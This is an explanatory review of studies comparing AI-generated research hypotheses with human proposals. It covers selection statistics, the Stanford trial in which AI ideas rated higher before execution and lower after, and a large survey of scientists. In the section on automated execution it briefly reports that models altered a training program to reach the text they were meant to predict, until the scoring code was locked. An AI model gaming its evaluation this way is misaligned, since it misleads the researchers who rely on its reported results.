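# When AI-generated research hypotheses outperform human proposals: definitions, tests and economic value

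## What it means for AI hypotheses to beat human ones

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write research hypotheses in large numbers, and several groups of researchers have compared those hypotheses with ones that people wrote. A hypothesis is a claim about the world, or about what a method will achieve, that a test could show to be wrong. Most systems that generate hypotheses use a language model, which is an AI system trained on text to produce text. The comparison matters because tests take time and money, so a laboratory can run only a limited number. An AI whose hypotheses were as good as the best human ones would deserve a share of the testing budget.

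Studies comparing AI and human hypotheses do not all agree, partly because their designs differ. Some researchers ask experts to rate untested ideas, while others carry out the ideas and evaluate the results. The human participants also differ in experience and in how much time they had. AI hypotheses can therefore outperform human ones in one study and not in another without either study being in error.

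### Hypotheses, proposals and agents

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them against data. One hypothesis it produced is "Images with human faces in unexpected contexts are more memorable." An experimenter could test this in a new experiment by showing people pictures of faces in odd and ordinary settings and counting how many of each they recognise later. If the odd ones do no better, the claim is false. A vaguer claim, invented here for comparison, is that surprising pictures engage people more deeply. It doesn't specify how to measure depth or which pictures count as surprising, so a defender could reconcile it with almost any result.

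This kind of vagueness occurs in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas from other people and from an AI. One participant found the assigned idea so vague that they would have had to make up the details of the method to proceed. The team stopped that project because its outcome would have measured the participant's idea instead of the assigned one.

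*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a hypothesis as a research background combined with one or more inspirations, meaning pieces of knowledge that nobody had yet connected to the question. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combined a background of multi-layer logistic regression with the chain rule from calculus as the inspiration. If this is roughly right, a model that has read very widely has an obvious advantage in producing combinations, but no obvious advantage in telling which of them are true.

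A research proposal, or idea, is a hypothesis together with a plan for testing it. Reviewers judge the two together, and a sound hypothesis can come with a poor experiment. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, gave human writers and an AI based on a large language model (LLM) the same form to fill in, with fields for the problem, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan.

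The AI in that trial was an agent, a language model set up to act over many steps. It searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, threw out near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. It ran no experiments. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that also plan and run experiments and analyse the data, so that each result can change what the agent tries next.

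### Three choices that fix a threshold

"Outperform" has no meaning until we specify the measure of performance, the human baseline, and whether we are comparing average ideas or the best ones. We can then set a threshold, which is the level of performance at which AI hypotheses count as equal to or better than human ones.

AI and human hypotheses can be compared by expert ratings, by test results, or by cost per confirmed hypothesis, which is total spending on generating, screening and testing divided by the number of hypotheses confirmed. Ratings are the quickest to collect, but they can cover several different qualities. Reviewers in the 2024 trial scored novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness as well as overall quality. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an AI could score well overall with ideas that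 nobody can carry out. Ratings and test results can also lead to different conclusions. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 trial, the AI's lead in the ratings disappeared.

The available yardstick depends on the field. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that in mathematics and program search a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it is generated. Researchers in those fields have little reason to ask for opinions. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so researchers often have to rely on expert ratings instead of results.

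Beating an average researcher is different from beating a field's best, or a field's best given months to think. The 49 idea writers whom Si and colleagues recruited had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, which is near the middle. The human baseline in that trial was therefore fairly typical ideas from capable researchers, most of them doctoral students, after less than a day's work. That baseline is reasonable for some purposes, but the trial does not show how an AI would compare with the idea each researcher would choose to spend a year on.

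Whether to compare average ideas or the best ones deserves more attention than it gets. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, note that a manufacturer wants every production run to be good, whereas an organisation seeking an innovation would accept twenty bad ideas along with one outstanding one. They criticise earlier brainstorming research for mostly counting ideas or averaging their quality. Averages are still the right comparison when someone will test every idea, and a hit rate (the share of tested hypotheses that the test confirms) is one such average. When a laboratory will test one idea in a thousand, the other 999 matter only for what they cost to produce and screen.

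*DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) compares five proposals that a language model generates with guidance from scientific laws against one idea that the model writes directly. It includes no human proposals. Separate statistical tests compare the maximum, mean and median scores of the five with the score of the one. The test of the maximum favours the five because the best of five draws from the same normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. The test of the mean is more informative because it doesn't have this bias, and both human experts and AI judges gave the guided proposals the higher mean score.

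With all three choices made, a threshold might work as follows. Ten professors in a field each spend three months choosing one hypothesis, and an AI system submits the ten it ranks highest. Laboratories test all twenty without knowing the source of each. The AI reaches the threshold if at least as many of its ten hold up as of the professors' ten. Twenty tests are too few to settle a close contest, but the terms of the comparison would be clear to everyone.

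A small study that finds no significant difference between AI and human ideas has not shown that they are equal, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added equivalence tests wherever its survey results pointed to no effect. These tests check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin. A claim that AI has "matched" human researchers needs the same kind of test.

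### The expected quality of a selected idea

Best-of-N means generating N ideas and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. Girotra and colleagues name four things that determine how good the chosen idea will be: the average quality of the ideas, the number of distinct ideas, how much their quality varies, and how well the judge can tell good from bad. More variation can improve the chosen idea even when the average stays the same. If every idea in one pool rates 5 out of 10, while half the ideas in another rate 9 and half rate 1, both pools average 5, but a competent judge will get a 5 from the first and very probably a 9 from the second.

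A standard result in statistics puts the four together:

expected quality of the selected idea = m + r × s × E(N)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the ideas' quality. Selection accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24.

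The formula follows from assuming that judges' scores and true quality jointly follow a normal distribution. An idea's quality is then the sum of two parts. The part predictable from its score equals m when the score is average and rises by r × s for each standard deviation above that. The other part is independent of the score and averages zero, so selecting on the score leaves its average at zero. The highest of N scores lies, on average, E(N) standard deviations above the mean score, so the expected quality of the top-scoring idea is m + r × s × E(N). Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, a paper about search algorithms, states the general version as a lemma and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

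An invented example illustrates the formula. Quality is measured on an open-ended scale, the spread is one point for both human and AI ideas, and the average human idea is half a point better than the average AI idea. The humans propose 10 ideas and choose among them fairly well, while the AI proposes 1,000.

| Invented case | m | s | Distinct ideas | r | Expected quality of the selected idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
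| Humans | 5.0 | 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 5.92 |
| AI, weak selection | 4.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 5.63 |
| AI, better selection | 4.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| AI, better selection, many repeats | 4.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 5.75 |

Although the AI is the worse generator in every case, it loses, wins and loses again as selection and variety change. With 1,000 distinct ideas, it overtakes the humans once r passes about 0.44. If only 100 of the 1,000 ideas are distinct, r has to reach about 0.57. Generating more ideas compensates poorly for a weak judge. At r = 0.35, the AI would need about 24,000 distinct ideas to match the humans, because E(N) grows more and more slowly as N rises. That value of r is roughly comparable to results in practice, where none of the AI judges that Bao and colleagues prompted to rate hypotheses had a correlation with experts above 0.35, though agreement with experts is only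 a proxy for agreement with the truth.

With the same numbers, the winner also depends on whether we compare average or selected ideas. If we compare average ideas, humans win in every row, 5 to 4.5. If we compare the AI's selected idea with a typical human one, the AI wins in every row, because even its lowest score, 5.63, is above 5. The winner depends on r and on variety only if we compare selected ideas from both sides.

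Comparing one selected AI idea with one selected human idea reveals very little about which side is ahead, so an anecdote about a single brilliant or foolish AI hypothesis is weak evidence either way. At r = 0.5, the AI's pick has an expected quality of 6.12, but individual picks vary with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, and human picks vary about as much. The AI's pick would be better in roughly 56 contests out of 100.

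A judge should not be expected to pick the very best idea from a large set. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a judge's scores must have a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality to give an even chance of picking the best of 100 ideas. Selection is still useful because even a much less accurate judge raises the expected quality of the chosen idea.

### Where the assumptions strain

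The formula assumes normal distributions and independent ideas, but research may well meet neither condition. The value of scientific ideas is plausibly skewed, with a few worth more than all the others combined. If so, the best idea in a large pool is further above the average than a normal distribution would predict, and spread and volume matter more than the table shows. A single r may also be too simple. A judge might be good at rejecting nonsense but poor at ranking the sensible ideas that remain, and the ranking of the top few determines which idea goes forward.

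Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Si and colleagues treated an idea as a duplicate if its text was too similar to an earlier idea's by a standard measure, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic remained. Using 200 instead of 4,000 in the formula lowers E(N) from about 3.62 to 2.75. Even those 200 may not be independent, because ideas worded differently can share a mistaken premise and fail together.

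Judges can also share errors, which limits how much a panel can raise r. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a judge's error as a lasting bias plus noise that changes with every judgment. Averaging over more judges removes the noise but leaves whatever bias they share. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, although their average looks much steadier than one judge's opinion. Arbuzov says language models trained on the same data are likely to share biases, so a jury of several models may be little better than a single model.

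It also matters who selects the ideas. The accuracy r describes the judge, not the generator, so if an expert screens an AI's ideas before the comparison, r reflects the expert's accuracy. Si and colleagues separated the two cases by running one AI condition with the agent's own top-ranked ideas and another with ideas that one of the researchers had picked from its output. A win in the second condition is a win for a person and an AI together, which may be what a laboratory wants to know about, but it doesn't show that the AI would win alone.

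### Threats to a fair comparison

When a model proposes a correct hypothesis, it may be recalling the answer from a paper in its training data rather than discovering it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues built their test from papers published in 2024. This protection weakens as newer models train on newer text, so they also automated the extraction of test problems, which lets others repeat the test on later papers. Bao and colleagues excluded preprints from arXiv, a large public archive of papers, because training data commonly includes their full texts. To keep the questions from revealing the answers, their software also discarded any problem description that contained a close paraphrase of a hypothesis in the original paper. Neither step can prove that a model had never seen an idea in some other form. Testing hypotheses about experiments that nobody has run yet is safer, but it requires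 waiting for the experiments.

Writing style can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, which defeats the purpose of a blind review. Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style, and an author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small check, expert judges who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Other differences, such as length, can remain. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a reviewer may assume that a longer proposal is more thorough even without guessing its source.

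Time and feedback are harder to equalise. Girotra and colleagues report that earlier brainstorming experiments comparing teams with individuals held total person-hours constant, but there is no equivalent unit for comparing a doctoral student's afternoon with 4,000 machine drafts. An experimenter can match the two sides on money, hours or number of ideas, and which is fair depends on the question. Someone deciding which source of ideas to pay for should let the AI submit thousands, because producing them cheaply is a real advantage. Someone asking whether the AI has better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, should give both sides the same number of attempts. Differences in feedback can also favour either side. An agent that sees the results of its first experiments before proposing the next has an advantage over people who must propose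 everything in advance, while people have the advantage if they have laboratories and the model has only text.

The last threat is that the public hears only of successes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which discusses companies that test many versions of a model and publish the best score, proves that the highest of several independent measurements of the same thing is higher on average than a typical one if the measurements vary randomly. This is because the highest falls below a given value only if all of them do, which is less likely than a single measurement doing so. Similarly, if a system proposes 1,000 false hypotheses and each is tested with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, about 50 will appear to succeed, and a report on the most striking of those would read like a discovery. A confirmed hypothesis is therefore much stronger evidence when the report includes how many others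 were tested. Zitnik and colleagues describe the evidence for AI systems that go from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

Selection inflates scores even when nobody hides anything. The idea with the highest score out of N is likely to be one that the judge overrated. Arbuzov gives the size of this effect, which grows with the number of candidates and the judge's error. In the invented example, if a score is true quality plus independent error, the score of the humans' chosen idea would exceed its true quality by 1.6 points on average. For the AI with 1,000 distinct ideas and r = 0.5, the excess would be 4.9 points. Comparing those two scores would therefore suggest a large gap when the true difference is 0.2. The remedy is to have judges who took no part in the selection score the chosen ideas again, or to carry the ideas out.

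## The Stanford trial: ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Carrying out a research idea can take months, and earlier teams that tested AI ideas by experiment tested only one or two each. A group at Stanford University tested enough to compare the results statistically. In the first stage of its trial, in 2024, experts rated untested ideas from people and from an AI without knowing which were which. In the second stage, in 2025, other researchers carried out 43 of those ideas, and a panel of experts rated the finished projects. Each of these 43 ideas therefore has an ideation score, given before it was carried out, and an execution score, given afterwards.

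Both stages concern natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Si and colleagues limited the trial to prompting, the search for better ways to word or sequence instructions for a language model. Prompting projects need little computing hardware, and one person can finish one in a few months.

### Writing and rating the ideas

The first stage involved 104 people. Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them; 24 did both, though nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers had published 12 papers each on average. They received $300 per idea, and the five whose ideas scored highest received another $1,000. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factuality, and the AI then supplied an idea on the same topic. Matching the topics kept either side from gaining an advantage by writing about more exciting subjects.

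The AI was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It chose 49 proposals from a much larger pool. Language models were bad at scoring papers individually, but when Claude was shown one accepted and one rejected conference submission, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Si and colleagues therefore ran a five-round tournament in which Claude compared pairs of proposals with similar scores and the one it preferred earned a point. One of the researchers also picked 49 proposals from the pool by hand, and only 17 of them matched Claude's selection.

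A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and the reviewers then wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the AI ideas chosen by the agent 5.64, and the AI ideas chosen by the researcher 5.81.

Si and colleagues tested the result in three ways, treating each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one data point. The second method accounts for reviews of the same idea not being independent, and the third for some reviewers being more lenient than others. The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three tests, and its lead in excitement was significant in two. On overall quality, the AI ideas picked by the agent scored 4.85 against 4.68 for the human ideas, a difference that was not significant in any test. The AI ideas picked by the researcher scored 5.34, and their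 lead over the human ideas was significant in two tests. The evidence is therefore strongest for novelty, and any overall advantage depended on a person selecting the ideas.

Individual ratings were noisy. Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers read finished papers. The score of any one untested idea therefore means little, though an average over 49 ideas can still reveal a difference between groups.

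The novelty of the AI ideas is also in some doubt. Reviewers did look for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents might be copied and to look for the originals. The experts judged 24% of 50 documents to be paraphrases of existing work or to borrow from it significantly. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying. A reviewer with half an hour and no particular reason to suspect copying could easily miss it too, so some of the AI's novelty score may reflect ideas taken from other people's papers.

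### Ideas written on request

Researchers do not normally produce ideas on request. They have usually tested an idea they are working on through some weeks of reading, arguments with colleagues and a failed first attempt. The human writers in this trial thought of most of their ideas on the spot, so those ideas had not been tested in this way.

This objection limits what the first stage can show, though perhaps by less than it seems. The writers ranked their idea near the middle of those they had actually worked on. They had already chosen those ideas as worth pursuing, so the middle of that group is probably better than the middle of everything they had thought of. The ranking is also each writer's own estimate.

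Si and colleagues planned to compare the agent's ideas with accepted conference papers, a much stronger human baseline because researchers chose to spend months on them and reviewers rejected many others. In July 2024 they had the agent write ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, a leading conference in the field, and stored them before the conference announced its accepted papers in October.

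The AI often repeated itself, although its instructions listed the titles of all its earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total number of distinct ideas levelled off, so a longer run would have added almost none. More recent models may still have this problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares AI ideas with those in published papers and finds that the AI ideas cluster around a narrower set of openings and approaches.

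The reviewers' comments gave some warning of the second-stage results. They complained that AI proposals left out how a step would work, used unsuitable datasets or relied on assumptions unlikely to hold. They criticized human ideas instead for being small extensions of known methods. One reviewer did not expect a human idea to be groundbreaking but thought it "will probably work".

### Carrying the ideas out

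For the second stage, which Si and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, 66 researchers signed up and 43 finished. Each received a random idea from within their preferred topics, so nobody could choose the ideas that looked more promising. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which kind they had. Participants had three months and earned $20 an hour plus $600 on completion. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each delivered working code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project.

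The groups were small, so random assignment left some differences between them. The people assigned AI ideas were more experienced, with a median of 11 papers against 5, but spent less time on the work, an average of 94 hours against 113. These differences would tend to push the scores in opposite directions. Reviewers rated both groups about equally on how closely they followed the original idea (6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and gave their code the same average score. The loss of 23 participants is a slightly larger worry, because people may give up sooner on a hopeless project, but Si and colleagues report that all but one left for personal reasons.

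| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value of the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

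The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' form, an overall score of 4 meant acceptable work that was not good enough for a major conference, and 3 meant a clear rejection. The two groups' scores also overlapped a great deal. Among the eight projects that Si and colleagues chose at random to print in full, overall scores ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 for the three human ideas and from 2.3 to 5.0 for the five AI ideas.

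### The larger fall and the final ranking

The evidence that AI ideas lost more points than human ideas is much stronger than the evidence that human ideas ended up ahead. Si and colleagues subtracted each idea's ideation score from its execution score and compared the average change in the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups' scores fell equally. It stayed below 0.05 on all four measures when the researchers counted each idea only once and corrected for testing several measures.

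Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas, which would otherwise hide the effect. That is a good reason for the design, but it can't have helped much here, because the scores before and after were almost uncorrelated, so subtracting one from the other removed little variation. The simpler explanation is that the fall is a bigger effect. On effectiveness, the AI went from a lead of 1.17 to a deficit of 0.66, a swing of 1.83, which 43 projects are enough to detect.

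The fall in the AI ideas' scores relative to the human ideas' may still be somewhat overstated. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for effectiveness at the ideation stage, but across that whole stage AI ideas averaged 5.48 when the agent picked them and 5.57 when the researcher did. The human ideas that people carried out had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all human ideas. If these differences were due to luck, the AI scores were likely to fall and the human scores to rise regardless of what the experiments showed. Using the averages for the whole ideation stage instead reduces the extra fall in the AI ideas' effectiveness scores from 1.83 to between 1.0 and 1.1. The significance test already allows for this kind of luck, so the finding stands, but the smaller figure is probably more accurate.

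The final ranking is less certain. With each of the 181 reviews as a data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty. With each of the 43 ideas as a data point, no difference was significant, and the p-values ranged from 0.175 to 0.586. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same paper mostly reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. The test on reviews was also one-sided, checking only whether AI ideas scored worse, while the test on ideas was two-sided. Halving the p-values from the test on ideas to correct for this would bring the lowest to about 0.09, which is still not significant.

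Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups' execution scores would differ, and they say they could not confirm it. The best estimate from the data is still a human lead of about half a point, but a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish that from no lead.

### Why the scores fell

The larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings does not seem to come from changes made while carrying them out. Si and colleagues listed every change and found about three per project for both AI and human ideas, all of them to experimental details. Some were unavoidable, as when an AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. The one clear difference was that six AI proposals called for people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, to judge the results, and the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one such case, a reviewer in the first stage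 had named the native speakers as a major strength, and a reviewer in the second stage criticised their absence. Leaving out all six projects made almost no difference to the extra fall in effectiveness, which was then 1.87.

Reviewers also had more evidence after the ideas were carried out. When they saw only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result. One wrote that an AI idea would be worth publishing at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed. Once reviewers had results, they relied on them. They gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it did little better than asking the model to show empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual ways of measuring success and high running costs, which they had almost entirely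 overlooked in the proposals.

All of this applied to the human ideas as well, but their effectiveness scores hardly changed. A plausible reason is that people had proposed modest changes to methods they already knew worked, so reviewers expected little and got roughly that. The AI had proposed more unusual methods, and reviewers scored them as if they would succeed. The trial did not test this explanation. An AI that writes persuasively about mechanisms that don't work would produce the same pattern.

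Ideation scores barely predicted which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For the excitement scores of AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. These figures are rough, because with 24 AI ideas an observed correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.3, and errors in the execution scores pull any correlation towards zero. But if the true correlation is near zero, choosing the top-rated idea from a large pool is hardly better than choosing at random.

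*HindSight* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges. It takes 200 AI ideas written from older literature and checks which of them resemble papers published later. The ideas that an AI judge had rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (rank correlation −0.29). This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because an idea without a match could still be a good one that nobody has tried.

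### Whether the result holds for stronger models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published repeat of the human execution trial with 2026 models, so there is no direct evidence on whether ratings of a current leading model's ideas would fall as much after researchers carried them out. The difficulty of rating untested ideas is less likely to have gone away, because it comes mainly from the reviewers and the lack of results.

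The closest newer test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., November 2026), had six language models write proposals from literature that ended in 2025 and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 points for expected success. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success. This fits the Stanford finding that AI ideas look better than they perform.

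*IdeaTaste* partly answers the objection about ideas written on request, because its human baseline consists of work that people chose to do and finish. But the comparison also favours the humans, because they had already run their experiments and could drop whatever failed, whereas nobody carried out the AI proposals. The review was only weakly blind, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers. Most of the models were small, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

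Other comparisons from 2026 give mixed results. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), expert graduate students compared proposals from a small, specially trained model with proposals derived from published papers on the same questions. Each side won 25 of the 60 pairs, and the other 10 were ties. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a researcher and three AI assistants each wrote plans for eight physics projects, and human reviewers rated the AI plans no worse than the expert ones. Experts had conceived all eight projects, so this tested planning rather than ideas. Neither comparison included experiments, nor did the survey in which Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers.

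*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares economics research by AI with research by people. It puts the AI 2.23 standard deviations behind on the quality of its ideas and 0.90 behind on how well it carried them out. If that is right, an AI that executes its own ideas competently would still face the harder problem of coming up with better ones.

### Letting models carry out the ideas

The main obstacle to repeating the trial is the labour, which took more than 4,000 hours for 43 projects. Si and colleagues had already tried to automate this work in 2024, but their agent often skipped or altered steps, so its results were misleading. In January 2026, Si, Yang and colleagues tried again with newer models and a narrower task in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One model proposes, in plain words, a change to an existing training program. A model then writes ten versions of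 the code for it, with up to two rounds of repairs, and the system runs the first version that fits the program. The result is scored on a benchmark, so no reviewer has to judge it.

The researchers set up two tasks. The post-training task was to improve the way a small existing model learns to solve mathematics problems within a fixed training time, scored by the model's accuracy on a standard set of problems. The pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of prediction error as quickly as possible. The researchers locked the scoring code for both tasks because, in early runs on the pre-training task, models had several times altered the program in a way that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict.

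When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% of them produced a valid result on the post-training task and 90% on the pre-training task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude's ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. A valid result means only that the program finished and produced a score, not that the code did what the idea described. In the human trial, reviewers had checked that the code matched the idea.

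The models then searched for better ideas over ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on the first task and 80 on the second. After the first round, they received earlier ideas and their results. Some of the new ideas had to combine earlier successes, and the rest had to differ from anything already tried. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, this worked much better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

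On the post-training task, the AI's best result was 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the original program and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate course that set the same problem. On the pre-training task, the best AI recipe took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the original. The best recipe by human specialists, from a public competition, took 2.1 minutes, making it more than nine times as fast as the AI's. The post-training result also owed much to tuning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found early on that a simpler training rule worked better for this task, then adjusted the numerical settings around it. Its best idea that required new code reached 67.4%.

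A typical idea was not much use. On the post-training task, the average accuracy of completed ideas was between 44% and 49%, depending on the model and the type of idea, so many made the program worse. The gains came from testing hundreds of ideas and keeping those that scored best. This is practical only when each test takes few resources and gives a clear result. In the human trial, by contrast, reviewers had to guess which ideas would work, and they did little better than chance.

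Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to have better ideas by rewarding it according to how well its ideas performed. Average accuracy on the post-training task rose from 25% to 34%, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. The model had learned to propose safer ideas. On the pre-training task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 in the last.

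These experiments used models from 2025 and did not test whether the winning ideas would also help larger models or work on other data. They also did not run human and AI ideas through the same system. The students and competition entrants had their own time, tools and feedback, so the figures compare the best results of two different processes. The experiments therefore can't replace a trial in which the same people carry out both human and AI ideas.

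## Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses drawn from their own papers

The Stanford trial covered a single branch of computer science. Bao and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about questions the scientists had already studied. The results below come from the fifth version of their paper, dated 3 December, which has a different title and emphasis from the first, posted in June 2026. Nobody tested the hypotheses, and Si and colleagues found that ratings of untested ideas can change a great deal once researchers carry out the ideas.

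### From preprints to hypotheses

The study used 121,640 preprints (papers that scientists post publicly before peer review), all from after 2023. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, read each paper and listed its hypotheses. It then summarised the background and ended with the question the paper addressed. Bao and colleagues call these the context and the puzzle. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten the lives of fruit flies.

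To screen out puzzles that nearly gave away the authors' answer, the researchers had a model reword 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses in 20 ways each and measured how similar each rewording was to the original. Since 95% of the rewordings scored at least 0.82, they discarded any context or puzzle containing a sentence whose similarity to the authors' hypothesis was above that level. Two graduate students then read 300 of the remaining puzzles. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and the other said 82%. They disagreed mostly about puzzles phrased as goals, such as how to clear the aged tumour cells that remain after chemotherapy, because that wording implies that some treatment will clear the cells without identifying which one.

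Twenty-six models from eight companies received only the context and puzzle, and each wrote as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. The newest models are from 2025, so the results don't describe the leading systems of late 2026. Each model had only one attempt at each puzzle and could not run an experiment or revise its answer.

Each author received five of these hypotheses. At least two came from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and at least two from other models. Within each group, Bao and colleagues chose the hypotheses that differed most in meaning, which made them easier to rate separately. Bao and colleagues did not select for quality, so the rated hypotheses were closer to typical AI hypotheses than to the best of many.

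Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants had to answer three practice questions correctly before they could start. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design a concrete test of it) and probability of being true, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

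### No human baseline for the ratings

The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses. They saw their own only to confirm that o3-mini had extracted them correctly, and nearly 99% were satisfied. They knew that the hypotheses they rated came from AI, and the consent page included a warning that some "may be intentionally weak". The survey ratings therefore can't show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones.

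Average ratings in all four fields were near the middle of the scales. On the probability scale, the middle meant an even chance that a hypothesis was true. Scientists might well give a colleague's untested hypotheses the same score.

Asking the authors to rate their own hypotheses would not have solved the problem, because they had chosen those hypotheses, worked on them for months and seen how the tests turned out. A fair comparison would need other experts in the same field to rate the AI and human hypotheses without knowing which were which, as Bao and colleagues suggest for future work. But authors who have already collected data on a puzzle are better placed than most reviewers to judge whether another answer to it is plausible.

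Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part. They resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but nobody could check whether the two groups had the same attitudes to AI. Early invitations drew hostile messages from some scientists and offers of collaboration from others. If scientists with either attitude were more likely to take part, the average ratings would shift. This should have less effect on comparisons between hypotheses that the same person rated.

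### Null hypotheses

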